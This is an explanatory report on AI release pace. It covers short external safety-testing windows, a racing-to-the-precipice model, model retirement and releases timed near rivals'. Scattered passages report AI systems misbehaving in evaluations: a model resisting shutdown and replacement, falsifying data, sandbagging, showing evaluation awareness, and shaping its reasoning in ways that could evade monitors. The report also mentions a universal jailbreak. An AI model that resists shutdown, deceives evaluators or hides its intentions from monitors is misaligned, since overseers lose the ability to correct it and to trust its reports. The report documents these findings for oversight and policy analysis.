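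Outside testers may also be unable to write freely about their access. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that testers sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. OpenAI has still published some criticism from testers, including Apollo's complaint in a system card about its short time with GPT-6 Astra.

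### System cards that came after the release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and that the card was not yet due because the release was "experimental". But within a week of launch, Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app, so calling the release experimental did little to limit who could use it.

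OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, and published its system card on February 25. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish its card. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier version loses half its share of revenue within about three months. If the same is true elsewhere, six weeks is a large part of a model's commercial life.

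Some system cards are published on time but incomplete. OpenAI added the section on o3's written reasoning to the o3 card eight days after the model's release. The 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Outside reports can take longer. METR published its evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on April 4, 2025, more than five weeks after the model came out.

When a card is late, customers and outside researchers have to decide whether to use the model before they can check what the developer tested, or for how long. A late card does not mean that the developer skipped the tests, but if it is still writing up the results at launch, it may have had little time to consider them before deciding to release.

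### What testers cannot do in a few days

METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first connect to the model, fix technical faults, and try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software fails or a task needs fixing. Several people then check suspicious runs for cheating.

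Testers use the practice tasks for elicitation, which means finding out how to get a model's best performance. A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the scaffold gives it the wrong tools. Testers need time to find out which, and if they stop too early, the model can look safer than it is. With o1-preview, small changes to the scaffold improved results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR ran out of time and could not set a confident upper limit on what the model could do.

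Long tasks slow each round of changes. If a model needs 12 hours for a task, a tester with three days can fit in at most six rounds, even with many copies running at once, and fewer if someone reads the results before changing anything. Testers also need harder tasks as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates were unreliable for models that could handle tasks longer than 16 hours of human work. Harder tasks take time to write, and METR also pays experts to attempt them to measure how long they take a person.

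Detecting rare behavior requires many runs. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. A tester who did only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, calculated as (1 − 0.0017)^100. With 1,000 runs, the chance would still have been 18%.

Apollo completed those 10,000 runs, and 20,000 more for comparison, within its three days, so its main difficulty was interpreting the results rather than computing speed. In 41% of samples at one setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, so its good behavior might not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. It had faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary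 experiments would have taken too long to develop.

Testers also need time with the version that users will get. UK AISI spent six hours attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way around them that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and had no time to confirm the fix independently.

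The same problem would arise if a tester found a flaw in the model itself. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, six days before release. If those results had shown that the model needed more training, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch to retrain it and have METR repeat its one-to-two-week evaluation. A late finding therefore puts the developer under pressure to add a filter or accept the risk.

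Besides time, Charnock and colleagues consider how deeply testers can examine a model and what the developer tells them about it. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions from METR, and METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, a judgment it had been unable to make about o3. Having that information for three weeks was probably more useful than a longer testing period would have been without it.

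### How many models one team can test

Suppose one team tests every major model from three developers and spends three weeks on each. If each developer releases four models a year, the team needs 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 weeks. If each releases six, it needs 54 weeks, more than a year. SwiftAlerts counted 15 major releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the year to June 2026, which would take 45 weeks. If the team spent the EU code's 20 business days, or four weeks, on each model, the same 15 would take 60 weeks.

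Even 45 weeks of testing would fit into a year only if the models arrived at regular intervals. If 15 models a year arrived at random, the chance of another arriving during a three-week test would be 1 − e^(−15 × 3/52), or about 58%. The team would then have to divide its staff, keep a developer waiting or skip a model.

METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A shortage of testers, as well as a developer's hurry, may therefore explain some short evaluations. More testers would help, but they would also take up more of the developers' time. Charnock and colleagues note that developers need staff to supervise outside access and protect confidential information, and that longer evaluations can interfere with release schedules.

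### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the choice between speed and safety in "Racing to the Precipice", first published in 2013. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

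A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if a disaster occurs, whoever wins. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.5. The leader therefore has to give up some safety to stay ahead. At a leader's safety level of *s*, the follower gets about *s* − 0.2 by winning and 0.5*s* by losing. The two are equal at *s* = 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader chooses

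*s* = lead ÷ *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster in the example rises to 80%. With *e* at 0.2 or less, the leader can afford full safety.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the better of two teams leads by 1/3 on average, and the best of five leads by 1/6. With *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. AI developers know a lot about each other's capabilities because public benchmarks rank their models within days of release.

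The percentages are only illustrations, since the researchers did not estimate the model from data. The model also assumes a single race with one permanent winner. In practice, frontier developers have overtaken each other about every seven weeks, and a developer that spends an extra month on testing can still sell its model afterward. That weakens the incentive to cut safety. But the OpenRouter estimates suggest that a developer loses much more of its share when it waits alone than when its rivals wait too.

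Another weakness of the model is that more safety always means less speed. In practice, testers can do some of their work while training continues, and businesses may prefer a more reliable product. On the other hand, in the model the winning team loses everything if there is a disaster, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real company may bear only part of the harm its AI model causes, and a shorter evaluation leaves it less sure of the risk. Both differences could make real developers less careful than the teams in the model.

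The effect of a small lead seems most likely to carry over. When developers are close together, each has more to gain from saving a week. Too few testing periods have been documented to tell whether this has shortened evaluations.

### The argument for small, frequent releases

Frequent releases could also make testing easier. If a new model differs only slightly from the last one, testers can reuse their tests and focus on what changed. Ordinary use of the earlier version will already have exposed some problems, and a small step is less likely to bring a dangerous new ability. On this view, a few days of testing for a minor update may be as good as several weeks for a model that took a year to build. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the most basic level of outside access may be enough for a minor update.

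OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a previous version can help in judging a new one. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitoring program to flag serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. Astra's count would be hard to judge without Sol's, but the comparison suggests an improvement. It is not conclusive, because Astra more often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

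Intermediate versions can also reveal a change early. OpenAI measured how well its models could follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions from monitors. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Without Sol, the increase would have appeared as a single jump.

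But small changes add up. If each of ten updates raised a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 5%, no comparison with the previous version would look alarming, yet the final rate would be 63% above the starting point (1.05^10 = 1.63). Testers therefore also need fixed limits. Some of their work, such as setting up access, debugging their software and checking for cheating, is the same however small the update is, so a developer that releases twice as often, with half the improvement each time, doubles the number of times they have to do it.

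A small change in a model's version number can also come with a large change in risk. GPT-5.5 was numbered as a minor update, but UK AISI found it to be the most capable model it had tested on individual cybersecurity tasks. The argument for short tests holds only if someone first checks that the change in the model is small, and for dangerous abilities that check is a large part of the evaluation.

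Developers can get much of the benefit of small steps without releasing each one if they give testers checkpoints throughout training. After METR's work on o3, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that testing during development may be important for reliable safety judgments. OpenAI had already done something similar in 2024, when outside testers began working on early versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch.

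## GPT-4o and the withdrawal of old models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was the default model in ChatGPT until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app. So many paying customers asked for it back that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

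OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls that style complacent and people-pleasing, and reports that some users had become attached to the model.

Lai (2026) read roughly 1,500 posts on X from the #Keep4o campaign and found the same two motives: people depended on GPT-4o for particular tasks and also felt they had lost a friend. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used 668,000 Reddit posts about AI products to compare opinion before and after each release. It found a backlash after the forced change to GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are probably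 not typical users, so the study is better evidence of what upset people than of how many were upset.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, along with three other models. Business customers could keep using it in custom GPTs (chatbots they had set up themselves) until April 3. OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4o because it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Three days before the withdrawal, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of those users had begun building their own versions.

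The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already moved everyone to GPT-5 in August and only paying users could choose to go back. It still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day.

Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use, so moving them from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did not change OpenAI's revenue from them. GPT-5 could raise profit only by attracting new subscribers, keeping people who might have left for a rival, or costing less to run. Removing GPT-4o made it harder to keep the subscribers who preferred it, which helps explain why OpenAI reversed the decision so quickly.

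### Switching the default and ending API sales

In a consumer app, the developer sets the default model and can move nearly everyone to a new one in a day. Conversations started with GPT-4o now continue with a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that large organizations' workspaces also switch to the newest models automatically, but that the organizations can turn some older ones back on for a limited time.

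API customers can usually keep using the version they named in their software until the developer retires it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its release, but will sell it through the API until April 2027. It will also sell two versions of GPT-4o until January 14, 2027, eleven months after removing the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the January date on October 14, 2026, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and it did not explain the shorter notice.

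Google has brought something like default switching to its API. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. On October 8 it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. When OpenAI, Anthropic or the French developer Mistral retires a model, requests to it fail and the customer has to choose a replacement. Google's method keeps the customer's software running, but on a model the customer may never have tested.

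Replacing a model can change costs as well as answers. Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Both models cost the same per token, but Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, which makes those requests slower and more expensive.

### How long versions stay on sale

The table gives examples from the developers' pages, including Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and from Releasebot's copy of Google's recent notes. For Google's models, the "withdrawn" date is when Google starts sending requests to another model.

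| Model version | Released | Notice given | Withdrawn from API | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o, second version | August 6, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 20 months |
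| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 9 weeks |

Notice periods vary as much as lifetimes. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. Before that, it gave more than six months for Claude 3 Opus. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* sets a six-month notice period for generally available models. Mistral announces a deprecation as soon as a replacement is available, so releasing a new model starts the retirement of the old one.

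For *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and colleagues collected the dates for 141 versions of text models from four developers. The median version stays in service for 16 months, with medians of 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. Many versions are still on sale, and leaving them out would have made lifetimes look too short, so the researchers used a method from medical statistics that counts each of them as lasting at least as long as it has so far.

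They then compared these dates with sales on OpenRouter. The median version falls to a tenth of its peak share after 5.5 months. The final notice of retirement comes about 11 months after release, when the version has 2.5% of its peak share and has earned 88% of the revenue it will ever earn there. At shutdown, it has about 1% of its peak share.

On OpenRouter, then, developers mostly retire models after customers have already moved to others. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each new model, set one year after release, so some customers may leave early because they expect the model to be withdrawn. But a date a year away gives them little reason to leave in the first three months, when half of the share disappears.

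A retirement date is weak evidence that a developer is trying to make its own product obsolete, because by then newer models, most of them from rivals, have already taken nearly all of the old version's share. Argon is an exception. Google introduced it as its most capable model, released the stronger Carbon four weeks later, and will have withdrawn Argon within about two months of its launch.

OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year after a typical frontier version's release, so a version that has fallen to 2.5% of its peak share in ten months could still be earning about a fifth of its peak revenue from its remaining customers (0.025 × 12^(10/12) = 0.20). Large companies, which mostly buy elsewhere, switch more slowly because they have to check a new model before using it, so retirement is more likely to force them to change.

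### Why developers retire models

Anthropic's main reason for retiring old models is capacity. A developer has to keep a model loaded on chips to answer requests quickly, so a model with few users ties up hardware that a busier one could use. Costs therefore rise roughly in line with the number of models kept available, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

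The number of models a developer serves depends on how often it releases them and how long it keeps them:

models in service = time in service ÷ time between releases.

Segreto found a 116-day gap between Anthropic's releases in 2024. At that pace, keeping each model for 16 months would mean serving about four at once. At the 29-day gap of early 2026, it would mean about 17. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models that it had not yet retired, although some of these, such as Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, share the same weights. Anthropic would have to retire each model after about four months to get back to four models at the 2026 pace. Faster releases therefore push developers toward earlier retirement even if they don't want to make their older products obsolete.

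In September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, rather than withdrawing them, to save capacity. It said it would keep serving the models until further notice. It announced the withdrawal of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 45 days later.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites other reasons for retiring older models, including declining usage for one group and better reliability and a simpler choice for another. OpenAI also describes newer models in general as safer, but its announcement about GPT-4o did not give safety as a reason for the withdrawal. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* did raise safety, arguing that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement, and that the campaign to keep it was itself evidence of a problem.

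### Why customers object

A business that builds software on a model has to test each replacement on its own tasks and often has to adapt its instructions and code. Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer with a lot of traffic can recover this cost within weeks through better or cheaper results, while a small one may never recover it. OpenAI's customers can also lose models they have fine-tuned, which shut down with their base model.

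Developers sometimes schedule a model's retirement before its replacement is ready. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a business customer noted that Google planned to deprecate Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on June 17, 2026, while their successors were still in preview. Google kept the two models running for more than five months after that date, but the customer could not have counted on this when planning the switch.

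Researchers need the model that produced a published result to check it, and money and time do not always make up for losing access. If a newer model gives a different answer, the original finding may have been wrong or the model may have changed, and researchers cannot tell which without the old version. Anthropic acknowledges that its retirements cut researchers off from models they are using in ongoing and comparative studies.

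### Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future models that it uses heavily internally. Storing the weights costs little compared with serving the model, and it means the company could bring the model back later.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. It did not promise to act on these preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then introduced both.

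Anthropic took these steps partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to behave this way if retirement is less final. It was also concerned that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which it calls its most speculative concern.

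thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these as excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Anthropic went partway in 2026. After retiring Claude 3 Opus on January 5, it kept the model available to paying users of its chat app and to API customers who ask for access, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, because the model had asked for a way to share its thoughts.

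Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. By early December 2026 it had retired seven more and still only hoped to make past models public again at some point.

### What retirement does to safety work

Retiring a model leaves the developer with fewer models to monitor. If someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer has to check every model it still serves and fix each one that is vulnerable. This is much more work with 18 models in service than with four. Older models may also have weaker safeguards that attackers already know how to defeat.

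But retirement also moves people from a model with a long public record to one with a short one or none. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, people had been using it for nearly 15 months. GPT-5 had no public record, and METR had spent three weeks testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been in use for a year when Anthropic announced its retirement. Judging by Sonnet 5.5's earliest retirement date, that recommended replacement had apparently been out for two days at the announcement and two months when Sonnet 4.5 shut down.

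A short track record matters most for problems that build up slowly. Outside testers with a few days or weeks could not have seen how attached some people would become to GPT-4o over many months. If a developer replaces its default model every few months, the next model may arrive before such a problem becomes visible, and researchers then have to work out whether their findings still apply to the new model.

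Keeping the old model in service for a while also lets the developer return to it if the new one has problems. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a day because it was still running the model for API customers. If testers or users find a serious flaw in a new model after the old one has gone, the developer must either keep the flawed model in use or leave its customers without a service. Preserved weights help, but the developer still has to find the hardware to run them. Running both models for a few months would avoid much of this risk, but it would tie up the computing capacity that developers free by retiring old models.

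## Releases that came close on a rival's, November 2025 to July 2026

A developer that launches a model soon after a rival's may have finished the model faster, for example by moving engineers onto it, and this can shorten the tests that run alongside training. It may instead have released a finished model sooner than planned, which takes days off the end of the evaluation window. Or it may only have chosen the hour of an announcement it was about to make anyway, which doesn't reduce testing.

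In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic released a total of five leading models in 13 days, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within minutes of each other. In July, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.

For each release, the table shows the age of the developer's own model that the release replaced or surpassed, and the number of days since a rival last launched a flagship or leading coding model. The rival launches exclude open-weight models other than Kimi K3.

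| Release | Age of the developer's own model | Days since last rival launch | Evidence about the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | 97 days (GPT-5) | 44 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | No reported change |
| Grok 4.1, November 17 | About 4 months (Grok 4) | 5 (GPT-5.1) | No reported change |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 18 | 238 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 (Grok 4.1) | No reported change |
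| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19 | 7 days (GPT-5.1) | 1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | METR had access from November 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24 | 56 days (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | UK AISI began testing on November 13 |
| GPT-5.2, December 11 | 29 days (GPT-5.1) | 17 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Reportedly moved forward from later in December, which OpenAI disputes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 73 days (Claude Opus 4.5) | 49 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | Apollo had a checkpoint from January 24 |
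| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5 | 49 days (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Launch reportedly matched to Anthropic's |
| Claude Opus 5, July 24 | 57 days (Claude Opus 4.8) | 8 (Kimi K3) | Speculation only |

*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) reports that the title of "best" model, judged "mostly on vibes", passed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 within November. Outside testers already had the last two models before Google launched Gemini 3, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not start building them because of it, although the sequence looks like a series of replies. According to miclchen, METR gave its preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 14, four days before Gemini 3 came out. Both companies could still have adjusted their launch dates after seeing Gemini 3.

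### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

On December 1, 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* describes the memo as a reaction to Google's new model, Gemini 3. ChatGPT's traffic was falling and OpenAI feared losing consumers to Google, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. Altman postponed work on advertising and other projects and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the memo also said OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that week, on December 11.

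Reports differ on whether OpenAI moved the date. *OpenAI’s Code Red*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, says the company had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the holiday season but moved the release up to as early as December 9. According to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, the Wall Street Journal reported that some employees wanted more time to improve it and that executives overruled them.

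Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, denied that the model was a direct response to Gemini 3. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes her as saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months.

OpenAI had probably chosen the launch week before Altman declared the code red, since he already announced it in his memo. That fits Simo's remark about the memo, but OpenAI could still have brought the date forward after Gemini 3 appeared on November 18. Simo had an obvious reason to deny doing so, because a rushed launch would suggest that OpenAI had fallen behind and cut corners. Reports of an earlier plan and an internal dispute over timing make it more likely that OpenAI changed the date, though both rely on unnamed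 sources.

GPT-5.2 was close to finished by then. OpenAI said that early customers, including the legal startup Harvey and the software company Notion, had used it for several weeks. Matt Shumer, an outside tester, had access from November 25, six days before the memo and 16 days before the release. Moving staff to ChatGPT in December could therefore have done little to finish the model faster. If OpenAI hurried, it did so mainly by releasing a nearly finished model sooner. The original plan was also for a December release, so any hurry moved the date forward by less than three weeks.

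OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 after 29 days, little more than half its average gap between releases that year. A typical model on OpenRouter would only just have reached its full share by then. But OpenAI lost little subscription revenue by replacing GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, and doing so might have kept some users from moving to Gemini. OpenAI also needed to impress investors. Fortune wrote that it was counting on raising another $100 billion.

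GPT-5.2 improved OpenAI's position in some kinds of work more than others. It matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's own test of professional work, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59.6% for Opus 4.5. But Willison thinks most programmers would agree that Opus 4.5 remained the best model for the next couple of months.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-5.2

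OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on the same day as the model it describes. OpenAI kept largely the same safeguards as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and tested final checkpoints for dangerous cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities. Before launch, it also ran the model on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and found that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of cases, a lower rate than GPT-5.1's.

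At launch, the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed part of the difference to grading errors and part to the model refusing some requests about illicit activity less often. It planned to investigate the drop in refusals for later updates. A company with no launch date to meet might have investigated before release, although developers often release models with small known regressions.

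OpenAI added another set of results on April 24, 2026, 134 days after releasing GPT-5.2 and a day after launching GPT-5.5. These tests measured how well a monitoring program could detect bad behavior from a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking overall, with a large drop in tests for sandbagging. In some cases the model's reasoning stated that it should not use a hint, but the model was still more likely to choose a wrong answer. Customers could not read about this weakness until OpenAI published these results. Haste may not explain the delay, since the test method was new in 2025.

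A short safety review was easier to justify for GPT-5.2 than for many models, because it did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on several tests of dangerous abilities. For example, it scored 69% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 80% for the earlier model, though it did better on a set of hacking puzzles, with 82% compared with 76%. According to the review that relayed the Journal's report, this release showed no sign of recklessness, but OpenAI probably could not give each model proper attention if it released one every month.

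### February 5, 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*. Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* says that OpenAI timed its launch to coincide with Anthropic's. OpenAI could not have trained, tested or packaged a model in those minutes, so reacting to Anthropic's launch could only have changed the hour of its own release.

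OpenAI had other reasons to choose that week. It had launched an app for its coding tool, Codex, on the Monday, and it advertised the app instead of ChatGPT during the Super Bowl (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). The game was on February 8, three days after the model came out. Companies usually buy Super Bowl advertisements months ahead, so OpenAI had probably planned a Codex campaign for early February before it knew Anthropic's launch date.

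On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Altman wrote that using the model to help build itself had greatly sped up its release. That would have shortened the project regardless of what Anthropic was doing. OpenAI released the model 49 days after GPT-5.2-Codex, whose system card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), is dated December 18.

Outside testers had little time with Opus 4.6. UK AISI had three working days, and Apollo received a second checkpoint on January 26, ten days before launch, according to miclchen. Anthropic could have been rushing to launch before a competitor, or it could have fixed its launch date early and finished training late. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 followed 70 days later, so the February release does not look early by Anthropic's own standard.

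miclchen's list of published testing periods includes neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The two OpenAI releases most often described as answers to a rival are therefore also among those whose outside testing is hardest to judge.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by July 27 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Running all the index's tests cost 35% less on K3 than on Opus 4.8. Eight days after K3's release, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 at the same price per token, and Opus 5 took first place on the index.

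K3 threatened Opus 4.8 in particular because it offered similar ability for less money. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that spring that several business leaders said their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. But K3 was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, and Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days and had to stop accepting new subscribers.

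Investors seem to have expected K3 to hurt other Chinese labs the most. Between July 15 and 17, shares in Zhipu AI fell by 35.1% and in MiniMax by 17.1%, while futures tied to Anthropic's planned share sale fell by 1.8%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to K3 alone, because company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and the US–Iran war also moved prices on those days. The Anthropic futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where there may be few buyers and sellers.

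Anthropic had its own reasons to release Opus 5. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that business customers had complained about the cost of using Fable 5. Opus 5 offered nearly the same ability at half the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* compares it mainly with earlier Claude models and does not mention K3. The date also fits Anthropic's usual schedule. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and the three previous gaps between Opus models were 73, 70 and 42 days, an average of 62.

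Moonshot's timing may have had little to do with Anthropic. K3 appeared just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek was also expected to release a model soon, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot may have wanted attention at the conference or a head start over DeepSeek.

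Anthropic could not have done all its testing of Opus 5 in the eight days after K3's launch. The *System Card* (2026) describes tests throughout the later stages of training, use by Anthropic's staff, and trials with outside customers. Two security firms also attacked the safeguards, Trajectory Labs for about 100 hours and 10a Labs for about 16, and neither found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of task.

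The card also shows that at launch Anthropic was still setting up a program to pay outsiders to find weaknesses in Opus 5. Before publication, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal records, which showed that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them. Anthropic agreed that this was a gap and said it would test this behavior in future assessments.

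UK AISI tested earlier snapshots of Opus 5, not the released version. Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's. On a harder simulation, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Anthropic says in its announcement that Opus 5 remains behind Mythos 5 in offensive cybersecurity. Its tests support this for writing working exploits, but UK AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

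Anthropic says it may omit some of its most demanding investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, when a model does not advance the frontier. A developer that has already tested a stronger model can therefore release a slightly weaker one with less work, and so respond to a rival more quickly. Omitting these investigations is reasonable only if the new model is weaker in every dangerous area, but the difference was small on UK AISI's simulations.

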